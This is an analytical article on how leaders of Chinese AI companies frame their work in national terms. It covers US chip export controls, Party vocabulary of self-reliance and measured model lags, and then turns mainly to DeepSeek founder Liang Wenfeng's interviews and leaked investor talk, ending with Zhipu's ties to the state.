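# Nationalist framing by the leaders of Chinese AI companies

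## The companies, the chip restrictions and the language of self-reliance

The leaders of China's top AI companies often speak of ending the country's dependence on American technology, closing the gap with the United States, or moving Chinese engineering from imitation to invention. This is national framing, a neutral term for describing a company's work by what it does for a country or as part of that country's effort. Nationalism is the stronger claim that one's own nation should prevail or take priority, and much national framing doesn't make that claim. The same executives also talk about profit, science and the benefit of humanity, sometimes in the same interview.

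Outside China, the subject matters mostly because of the race argument, the claim that slowing down AI development for safety is unwise because a rival country will not slow down. Chinese founders' statements about their aims are part of the evidence for or against that claim, but they are harder to assess because most reach English readers in translation.

### Four companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund he had co-founded, provided the money, so DeepSeek could start without outside investors. DeepSeek's R1 model made it famous abroad in January 2025.

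Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is its founder and chief scientist, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Its models are called GLM. Since January 2025 the company has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive US technology without a licence.

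Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2023. Its latest large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has three trillion parameters. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the world's top open model once Moonshot published it.

Alibaba, founded in 1999, is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group with shares trading in New York and Hong Kong. AI, including its Qwen models, is one of its several businesses. In September 2023, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) became chief executive and Joe Tsai became chairman. *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, profiled the three founders, Liang, Tang and Yang, rather than Alibaba's executives. Alibaba's executives speak more carefully than the founders because they represent a large public company.

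### Compute, open weights and distillation

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a company needs to train and run a model. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the chips that most developers want, and Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips at a lower price. DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training.

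A company that releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. Founders usually call this "open source", which is a looser term. MERICS points out that the companies keep back the training code and data, so outsiders can build on the model but can't recreate it. Open weights suit universalist language about AI for everyone, since an American start-up can run a Chinese model on its own machines. But the Chinese government has also long promoted open source as a way to depend less on foreign technology companies, so a founder who praises openness may be appealing to either idea, or to both.

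Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is the most sensitive of the technical subjects because it bears on whether a company has invented something or copied it. American AI companies and security agencies stepped up their accusations against Chinese developers in the autumn of 2026. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two months of silence from Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), reports Moonshot's earlier answer that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came mainly from original architecture. She Zongming argues that K3.1 Pro, which arrived after the American firms had strengthened their defences, is a counterexample to the charge that Chinese models depend on distillation. That inference is weak, because an outsider cannot tell how well the defences worked or what any developer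 had collected beforehand.

### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Entity List restricts named organisations. From October 2022 the US government went further and restricted whole classes of chip for the whole of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, began with the chips themselves. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the sequence, American officials then went after the software and machinery for making chips, and after that the components for building the machinery. The main steps were these:

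- In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600). CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the research service of the US Congress, notes that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.
- In October 2023 BIS changed what it measured, adding a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and so caught the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity.
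- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop Chinese companies getting computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20, with a presumption of refusal. By August it had reversed course and approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the chip.
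- In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the company's second-best AI chip. BIS began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026.
- In August 2026 the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that the Chinese government granted case by case. Most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.
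- On 17 November 2026 Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive gave no reason.
- On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule took effect against renting. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.

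Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 750 H200 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally removes most of the old Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) announced it under the heading "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", so the American side also frames AI in national terms.

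By 2026 the Chinese government was also restricting companies' access to chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large imports. The US government had cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba. The Chinese officials wanted less dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. An executive who praises self-reliance may therefore be praising a policy that goes against the company's commercial interest by making its next model harder to train.

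### The official vocabulary

Three Chinese expressions come up again and again, and they have different origins.

科技自立自强 (*keji zili ziqiang*), or "science and technology self-reliance", is a Communist Party phrase. Its second half, 自立自强, more literally means standing on one's own feet and making oneself strong. The Party's Central Committee adopted the phrase in October 2020 as the "strategic support" for national development. Chinese readers will be reminded of a slogan from Mao Zedong's time, 自力更生 (*zili gengsheng*), which means regeneration through one's own efforts.

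The phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable", comes from discussions of computer security and government purchasing, where the worry was foreign equipment that the buyer could not inspect or replace. Xi Jinping applied it to core technologies in general in a speech to scientists in May 2018. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" through an "independent and controllable" system of hardware and software (MERICS translation). A company that sells to ministries or state-owned firms has an ordinary commercial reason to use the phrase, because it describes what those customers have instructions to buy.

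卡脖子 (*qia bozi*), an everyday idiom meaning to seize someone by the neck, became political in 2018, after the US government cut the telecoms maker ZTE off from American components. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, then ran a long series on 35 technologies in which foreign suppliers had this hold over China. English translators usually write "chokepoint" or "bottleneck", but both lose the implication that someone is doing the choking.

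Some of these phrases are more informative than others. An executive who uses *zili ziqiang* is repeating the Party's wording, which may show little more than politeness towards officials. *Qia bozi* is closer to a complaint, but so many people use it about so many things that it does not prove political conviction either.

Only some of this language responds to the export controls. MERICS describes the stress on sovereignty in AI as fairly recent, with earlier official documents still calling for international cooperation, and links the change to American policy. But in chips, according to CRS, the Chinese government had already set out in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, to build a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030.

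Outsiders also apply labels to Chinese AI companies, and the founder of a model company can acquire one without asking for it. In a February 2026 commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, Stefanie Kam wrote that China's AI start-ups are increasingly cast as "national champions", though most of her examples make chips or robots. MERICS found that chipmakers receive the most state support and that model developers receive much less direct support.

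### How far behind the Chinese models are

Company leaders often give their own estimates of the gap with the United States, which can be checked against measurements from late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first publicly available closed model that had an equal or higher score on a common index, and defines the lag as the number of days between the two. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

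Kimi's lag depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and would have been 52 counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. The lag was longer by December only because it grows by a day every day until the next release. A founder speaking at a launch is therefore always speaking when the lag is most flattering. For comparison, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

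Other measures show longer gaps. On the research organisation Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model and put it six to seven months behind. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the Kimi model 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

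All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with America. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the true Chinese lag could be smaller, but American laboratories also have unreleased models, which could make it larger. A leader's claim of "a few months" is within the measured range, while a claim of "years" or "no gap at all" would need support from a different measure.

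China has far less AI computing power than the United States. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Satellite images examined in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026) suggest that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one. Two executives could therefore give opposite accounts of the gap between Chinese and American AI and both be right, if one is describing current models and the other the computing power available to train future ones.

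### Reading a statement

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how self-reliance, catching up and nationalism differ. She Zongming reports a forecast by Artificial Analysis that publishing the weights would cut the best closed model's lead over the best open one from 12 points to 3. This is a claim about catching up, and it could be true even if the model was trained entirely on Nvidia chips. Moonshot would have been claiming self-reliance if it had announced that it trained the model on Huawei chips and that no foreign government could stop the next one, even if the model was much weaker. Nationalism requires a further claim, such as that Chinese models ought to defeat American ones. She Zongming's verdict, written in English in a Chinese text, was "China is back". This is national framing because it presents one company's product as a country's comeback, but whether it is also nationalism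 depends on what the comeback is meant to achieve.

Four questions help in placing any statement of this kind.

1. Who is "we"? It may be the company, the Chinese AI industry or the nation. Chinese sentences often leave the subject out, and then the translator has to supply one. Even single words can mislead: 国模 (*guomo*), the shorthand in She Zongming's headline, contains the character for "nation" but is short for "domestically produced large models", and a translator who writes "national models" has raised the temperature.
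2. Who or what is the rival? OpenAI or Anthropic is a commercial competitor, and the US government is something else. Sometimes the opponent is no one in particular, only dependence on a supplier or an unsolved research problem.
3. What is to be gained? Customers, a secure supply of chips, scientific credit and national power are different prizes. A speaker who wants the first may find it useful to mention the last.
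4. Who was listening? A founder may be addressing officials, investors, possible recruits or foreign customers, and each audience rewards a different emphasis. It also matters whether the speaker expected publication, because a remark from a private meeting has had fewer reasons to please the authorities but usually reaches the public with weaker proof that anyone made it.

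## DeepSeek: what Liang Wenfeng said in public and in private

Liang Wenfeng has said very little in public. Before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, he had given two interviews, both to Waves, a Chinese business outlet under the media company 36Kr. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity, he otherwise kept mostly out of sight, though he attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang that month.

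Liang made his longest statement to investors online on 20 May 2026, speaking for nearly four hours. He didn't mean to publish it, but a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July. Some of DeepSeek's investors have vouched for the transcript, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

### May 2023: curiosity

Waves published the first interview on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu Lili (2023) asked Liang why a hedge fund would train language models. He answered, in Cosmia Nebula's translation, that it was "driven by curiosity". He wanted to test conjectures, such as the idea that human thought is essentially a process of language, which would mean that human-like AI might emerge from language models. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason if he had to. He compared buying chips to buying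 a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it.

High-Flyer stockpiled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021. The American export controls were seven months old at the time of the interview, and Liang didn't complain about them.

Liang hardly mentioned China, except as a place to hire. Asked whether he would recruit from the big American laboratories, he said that a company planning for the long term could find plenty of suitable people at home. He planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and he objected to "monopolizing the technology in the hands of a few people and companies", without mentioning countries. He did foreshadow what he would say a year later when he said that innovation is expensive and wasteful, so it happens only once an economy has developed far enough to afford it.

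### July 2024: from freeriding to contributing

The second interview came out on 17 July 2024. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had started a price war with its V2 model, which cost one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. V2 was cheap partly because DeepSeek had redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, so that it used only 5% to 13% of the usual memory. Most Chinese companies at the time copied the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model, and built applications on top. Yu asked why DeepSeek hadn't done the same, and Liang's answer became an argument about China. The English wording below comes from *Deepseek*, an annotated translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, except where Cosmia Nebula's version differs.

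Liang said that for thirty years Chinese companies had habitually let others do the inventing and made their money from applications. They treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, as something that fell out of the sky, as if they could lie at home for 18 months and wait for better hardware and software. Now they were treating the scaling laws of AI, by which larger models reliably do better, in the same way. But generations of people in Western-led technical communities had worked to produce those improvements, he said, and Chinese companies overlooked that work because they had taken no part in it.

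From this history, Liang concluded that "as the economy develops, China should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding". He seemed to be suggesting that China had benefited from a largely Western body of knowledge and owed something in return. This is an unusual thing for a Chinese executive to say under American sanctions, when the obvious complaint is that foreigners are holding China back.

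Liang also argued that China could now afford to pay for innovation, since ByteDance and Tencent earned profits that were high by any country's standards. He accepted that borrowing had suited China when it was poorer. His term for it, kept in Cosmia Nebula's translation, was 拿来主义 (*nalai zhuyi*, "take-ism"), which the writer Lu Xun coined for taking whatever is useful, regardless of its origin. Liang said Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. As evidence he recalled the reaction to ChatGPT, when Chinese investors and large technology companies judged the gap too wide to close and put their money into applications.

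Liang argued that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years by which people often say Chinese AI is behind. Working faster can shorten a delay, but an imitator still has to wait for someone else to make the thing it will imitate, so China "will always be only a follower" unless some of its companies explore on their own. Liang applied the same reasoning to chips. He credited Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community, which can see the next generation of technology coming, whereas Chinese chip designers work from second-hand information. He concluded that somebody in China had to stand at the frontier.

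The claim about confidence is the weakest part of this. DeepSeek had a rich parent company and a stockpile of A100s, so Liang had less reason than most founders to find capital scarce. In the same interview he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". More confidence would not fix that shortage. He didn't go on to criticise the American government or call on Chinese companies to buy Chinese.

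Liang's case for open publication fits the argument about freeriding, since a company that publishes its inventions is doing what he thought China as a whole should do. He said that keeping a model closed protects it only for a while, so DeepSeek's real protection was its team, and it lost nothing by publishing papers and weights. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned the company respect and attracted researchers.

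Liang spoke of taking part in a global wave of innovation, not of beating America. He attributed Silicon Valley's surprise at V2 to seeing a Chinese company "joining their game as an innovation contributor". He said that OpenAI "is not a god" and might not always be in front, but he gave no reason why the company that overtakes it should be Chinese. ChinaTalk's subtitle calls DeepSeek the quiet giant leading "China's AI Race", but the race is ChinaTalk's addition, and its introduction points out that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention competition. The kind of contributor Liang described publishes what it finds, so its competitors can use it straight away. That makes joining different from winning, even if a country that stops following must sooner or later lead.

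The interview also contains Liang's first numerical estimate of the gap between China and the world's best. He thought the best Chinese work needed about twice the computing power because its model structure and training methods were weaker, and twice that again because it used data less efficiently, or four times as much in total. ChinaTalk's translation compares China's best with the world's best. Cosmia Nebula's uses the phrase "compared to the best domestic or foreign level", which doesn't compare China with other countries, so someone who read only that translation would not know that Liang was estimating a national gap.

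### The meeting of 20 May 2026 and the leaked transcript

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. By the spring of 2026 it was negotiating its first outside investment, and he invited prospective investors to an online meeting. Reports of the meeting appeared well before the text did. On 18 June, Liu (2026) wrote about the "legendary" four-hour meeting in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*. The same day, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed to investors his commitment to AGI.

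Late on 22 July the Chinese outlet Elsewhere published *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) (roughly, "What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"), a collection of 52 remarks from several sources, with a warning that the wording might differ from the original. A PDF of the whole talk began to circulate that night. The next morning the business site Huxiu published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) ("A record of Liang Wenfeng's talk from a WeChat group"). In a note to readers, Huxiu explained that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it, that the text did not identify the speakers, and that Huxiu had not heard the recording.

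The best evidence that the transcript is genuine comes from *National Business Daily*. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to its reporters, Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026), that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic, as reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么?* (a 7,300-character digest). The session lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. Liang presented for two and a half hours, then answered questions for about one. The full transcript is about 34,000 characters long. Bloomberg, however, did not verify the text, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions.

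An investor can vouch for the gist of a four-hour talk but hardly for every word, and the versions differ. Tencent's technology news service sorted the remarks into 118 items. In Wallstreetcn's copy, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* ("Four hours, 118 answers"), Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession to others, while another circulating text has "open-sourcing". The two phrases differ by one character in Chinese, and only "open-sourcing" makes sense here.

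English readers are further removed from Liang's words because they rely on translations. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, edited a translation by Anthropic's model Claude, while The Low Down, the newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, translated part of the question session. In one answer in The Low Down's translation, Liang says it is fairly certain that DeepSeek's coding agent will reach the "office" level, and less certain that it will reach "MIS". Momentum Works explains "MIS" as the name of DeepSeek's own training software, but that would be an odd target for the company. More likely, the speech-recognition software misheard Opus and Mythos, the names of two lines of Anthropic models. If so, Liang expected DeepSeek to catch up with Opus but was less sure about the stronger Mythos, which makes this one of his more precise statements about the gap with American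 models.

The transcript is therefore good evidence of what Liang argued to his investors, and weaker evidence for any single number or turn of phrase.

### Liang's estimates of the gap

Two years after saying that China lacked confidence more than capital, Liang told the investors that the gap with the United States was due to resources. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous month or two. If that is right, the company had far less computing power than the analyst Dylan Patel had guessed. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cited his guess that DeepSeek owned more than 50,000 of the chips.

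Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript's most quotable lines, sums up his position as 12 to 18 months behind the United States and trying to catch up using one-twentieth of the computing power. It is unclear whether the one-twentieth figure compares companies or countries. China's and the United States' shares of the world's AI computing power differ by a factor of only about seven, so the figure fits a comparison between DeepSeek and a leading American laboratory better than one between the countries.

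The figure for the delay also varies. Elsewhere in the transcript it ranges from six months to two years, and Liang names a target of six months, or even three. All of these except three months are longer than Epoch AI's average of four months. Yet according to Ifeng Tech's digest, he also thought Chinese models might be able to substitute for foreign ones within the year, though he added that this would still not be AGI.

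These statements are easier to reconcile if he was measuring different things. A test score measures what a released model can do today. Liang seems to have also been thinking about model size and how many experiments a company can run before it commits to a large training run. Most laboratories now use designs in which only some of a model's parameters process each token. He estimated that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions in the largest Chinese ones. The American figure is his guess, since the companies rarely publish such details. To train a model as large as the American ones, he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting chips for research. He said that DeepSeek would not compete at that scale for now and would first do what it could with smaller models.

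He saw almost no gap in talent. He said the researchers on both sides were much the same people, since many of those in America are Chinese and it was fairly random who had gone abroad and who had stayed. If researchers in China lagged at all, he said, it was because they had fewer chips and so could run fewer experiments. In the 2024 interview, he had instead blamed the habits of Chinese business and said the remedy was a change of attitude.

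The claim that computing power explains nearly everything also suited an audience of investors, because it implied that their money would be effective. But some of Liang's answers weakened that pitch. In The Low Down's translation, he says that China is also behind in high-quality labelled data because OpenAI, Anthropic and others started earlier, and that catching up would take time and more capital would not help much. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. He expected the problem to be largely under control within a year. When an investor asked him where Chinese models were stronger, he claimed a structural advantage in cost and product but doubted that there was a broader one.

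### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Liang's talk was most national in its framing when he discussed domestic chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the transcript, concludes from the phrase "historic mission" and similar language that Liang has somewhat settled into the role of national champion.

In the Chinese text, the phrase refers to something narrower. Developers have long complained that Chinese chips are hard to use because they lack anything like CUDA, the software platform that most AI code for Nvidia's chips depends on. Liang spoke of overturning that reputation as a possible mission, and he thought it could happen within a year, partly because AI can now write much of the missing software. DeepSeek was also building up TileLang, a higher-level programming language that lets engineers quickly rewrite Nvidia's library of routines and then adapt them to Huawei's hardware.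 In addition, chips designed purely for AI no longer need to stay compatible with the video game graphics cards from which Nvidia's designs descend.

Liang said that replacing Nvidia's chips would be difficult if Chinese companies could buy them normally, but that because of the American export controls, everyone has to make the domestic ones work. He described the remaining hardware gap as "four times plus two years", meaning that four of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips do the work of one GB300 and arrive two years later. He could accept paying twice the price, but production was too limited. Huawei had set aside about 16,000 of the chips for DeepSeek, while the large internet companies were getting more than 100,000. He did not expect to train his biggest models on Huawei hardware in 2026, but thought he might in 2027 or 2028.

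Meanwhile, nearly all the machines Liang was due to receive in the following months were Nvidia's. He told the investors that he would gladly spend all their money on chips within half a year, even at a premium, if he could find enough for sale. He said that spending 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) by the end of the year would already be a triumph for his purchasing department.

According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek spent money on Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. ChinaTalk doesn't say which rules the chips broke. He most likely meant American export law, but the Chinese government also restricted imports of Nvidia chips, so he could have meant Chinese rules. The remark comes from a machine-made transcript that nobody at DeepSeek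 has confirmed, so it doesn't prove that the company broke either country's law. It does suggest that, when speaking to investors, he treated access to foreign chips as an advantage over domestic rivals.

Liang's two positions on chips are compatible because they concern different periods. DeepSeek needed Nvidia's chips for its 2026 models and wanted Huawei's to be good enough for later ones. If it could have managed without Huawei, the money it spent there is better evidence of a national motive than the word "mission". DeepSeek also had a strong commercial motive to cultivate another supplier, because its supply of Nvidia chips depended on two governments.

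### Goodwill and restraint

Domestic chips took up a small part of the talk. Liang opened by describing DeepSeek's purpose in terms of humanity. He said the founding team had set out with great goodwill towards the world to make something useful to people, and had not been thinking about money or a stock-market listing. The goal was AGI, and he described the way there as a staircase. The industry had climbed from language models to models that reason step by step, and then to agents that carry out tasks. The next step was a model that keeps learning as an employee does in a new job, followed by models that develop their own successors and, finally, robots.

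Liang repeatedly used the word 克制 (*kezhi*), "restraint". DeepSeek set its prices so that a server would pay for itself in ten months. He called this a reasonable profit, though he could have doubled the price without losing many customers. He said employees cheered in the company chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter. The company did not want to become the next Tencent. Liang thought AI might eventually account for a tenth or more of the economy, and that a company that tried to keep all of that for itself would meet so much resistance that history would leave it behind. He thought DeepSeek was more likely to reach AGI if it asked for less.

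Liang himself pointed out that restraint was also good business. Anyone may download DeepSeek's open models and sell access to them, but Li and Wen quote him as saying that outside companies cannot match DeepSeek's costs and so make no profit at the ten-month price. Low prices help users, and they also leave DeepSeek as the cheapest seller of access to its own models. Liang nevertheless said he hoped that others would run the models and worried only that they would do it badly.

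In this vision, China is mainly a manufacturer. Liang expected the country to have the largest AI capacity, as it does in other industries, because it would have the most electricity and perhaps the most chips. He also expected Chinese AI to be systematically cheaper than foreign AI, with little difference in quality. ChinaTalk calls this role a "token factory". The forecast is ambitious for China, but American companies may well keep the technical lead under it. It also seems at odds with his 2024 complaint that China was content to make money from other people's inventions.

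### After the leak

The transcript went viral within a day. Chinese media focused more on Liang's admissions than on his vision. The financial news outlet Yicai and others reported that he had spoken of relying on Nvidia's chips and of China's persistent lag. WeChat, where the text had first spread, removed links to it.

DeepSeek was by then negotiating a second round of investment. On 25 July, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company had verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing in the coming days as planned. Their anonymous sources said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. According to ChinaTalk, he was reportedly furious and also pushed back the plans for a stock-market listing. Neither account establishes what upset him. It may have been the content of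 the reports, or that someone in a group he had picked himself had broken a confidence.

Neither the pause nor Liang's candour about Nvidia and the American lead visibly put investors off. The first round, which closed on 16 June, had raised about 51 billion yuan (about $7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek originally wanted at least 10 billion from the second round, but repeatedly raised the target. On 22 October, Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) ("DeepSeek raises 100 billion, a step closer to listing"), citing Bloomberg, put the final amount at about 100 billion yuan, on a valuation of 500 billion before the new money. A week later, TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* ("DeepSeek's hundred-billion funding revealed") cited foreign media reports of 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, 27% of it state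 capital.

Much of the money will go into computing power, where DeepSeek's talk of a mission has led to a construction plan. According to Huxiu's October report, DeepSeek intends to build a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Liang said he would need 200,000 to match the largest American models. Huawei can at first deliver only about 16,000, the same number as in the transcript, and it has raised the price. DeepSeek could not begin training a model on them before the end of 2026.

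### Public and private speech compared

Liang's "we" is clearer in public than in private. In 2024 it often meant China, as when he said that for thirty years "we basically didn't participate in real technological innovation". With the investors it usually meant DeepSeek. But when he explained "our" gap with the United States, he switched within a few sentences from China to his own stock of chips and back, which is one reason the one-twentieth figure is hard to interpret.

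Liang did not cast the United States as an enemy in public or in private. In 2024 he criticized a Chinese habit of imitation. In 2026 he talked about beating OpenAI, but as a commercial competitor. He said that if OpenAI aims to capture 5% of the world's economic output, it will lose to anyone content with 1%, who will in turn lose to someone content with 0.1%, and so on until the revenue is too small to keep a company alive. He expected some of OpenAI's challengers to be Chinese, because Chinese companies settle for less.

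Liang's more immediate rivals were Chinese companies, although outsiders read his rhetoric as part of a contest with America. He offered help to Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, but remarked that Zhipu's open-sourcing, unlike DeepSeek's, felt forced, and that China had far too many companies building foundation models. He worried most about losing staff to companies in Beijing and Shenzhen, and keeping his team together was the one interest he would not compromise on. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 authors, ten of whom had already left when it came out in April. Huxiu names Tencent and ByteDance among the companies that hired DeepSeek's researchers away. The headline of Liu's article calls a ban on poaching staff the "hardest red line" of the funding deal.

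In 2024, Liang wanted scientific credit for DeepSeek and, through it, for China. He told the investors that the goal was AGI, with a reasonable profit along the way. He did not describe national power as a goal in the interviews, and in the transcript even his remarks on domestic chips are about having something to train on. He did not present DeepSeek as an arm of the state either. He said a company has to earn its living because, in The Low Down's translation, "the government won't give me a single cent". A few weeks later, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state vehicle, invested about 1 billion yuan, which qualifies his remark even though the money was not a subsidy.

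The difference in audience explains much of this. Readers of Waves included the young researchers Liang hoped to recruit, and he told the interviewer that the hardest problems attract the best people. An appeal to stop imitating and start inventing suited those readers and was unlikely to displease officials. The investors needed to hear that he could get chips and would one day make money. At the start of the question session, the host asked them not to record the screen or pass on sensitive details, especially the number of chips. Liang therefore had reason to think his remarks would stay private, and he was franker about Nvidia than he had ever been in public. But the audience still influenced what he said. ChinaTalk counted more questions about training on domestic chips than about any other subject, and Liang had good reason to sound confident about them because he was raising money.

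## Zhipu and the January 2026 summit: a sanctioned company admits the gap

Four months before Liang told his investors how far behind China was, some of his competitors said much the same in public. On 10 January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He had several reasons to sound more confident. Zhipu's shares had started trading in Hong Kong two days earlier, the company is closer to the Chinese state than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, and the US government had been restricting its access to American technology for a year.

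### Zhipu's ties to the state

Zhipu began as university research. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the conference, Tang recalls that his Tsinghua laboratory was doing well internationally with knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of links. The laboratory dropped that work in 2019 to build large models, and he and his colleagues founded Zhipu with what he called strong support from the university. He called this 成果转化 (*chengguo zhuanhua*, "transforming achievements"), the formal term for turning university research into a business. Tsinghua is a public university, so the state was involved in Zhipu before the company had a product.

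ChinaTalk describes Zhipu as focused on state customers. The company's accounts are consistent with that description but don't prove it. Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that 74% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. Ministries and state-owned firms often buy software this way to keep their data in-house, but so do private companies with confidential data.

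Estimates of the state's investment are less reliable. In June 2025, OpenAI put it at more than $1.4 billion. Zhipu's prospectus says the company raised about 8.4 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) over eight rounds before the listing from all investors, including private companies. OpenAI may have counted promised money or some other kind of support, but if it didn't, its figure is too high.

The founders also have more control than the label "state-backed" suggests. Tang, chief executive Zhang Peng, chairman Liu Debing and their associates have agreed to vote together. In July 2026 they held nearly 30% of the shares, the largest single block, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Zhipu's origins, customers and some of its investors tie it closely to the state, but those ties do not mean that officials run the company.

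### The Entity List and Zhipu's reply

BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The committee of American officials that decides these cases can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one (Federal Register, 2025). The US government generally refuses licences to supply a listed company (Malay Mail, 2025).

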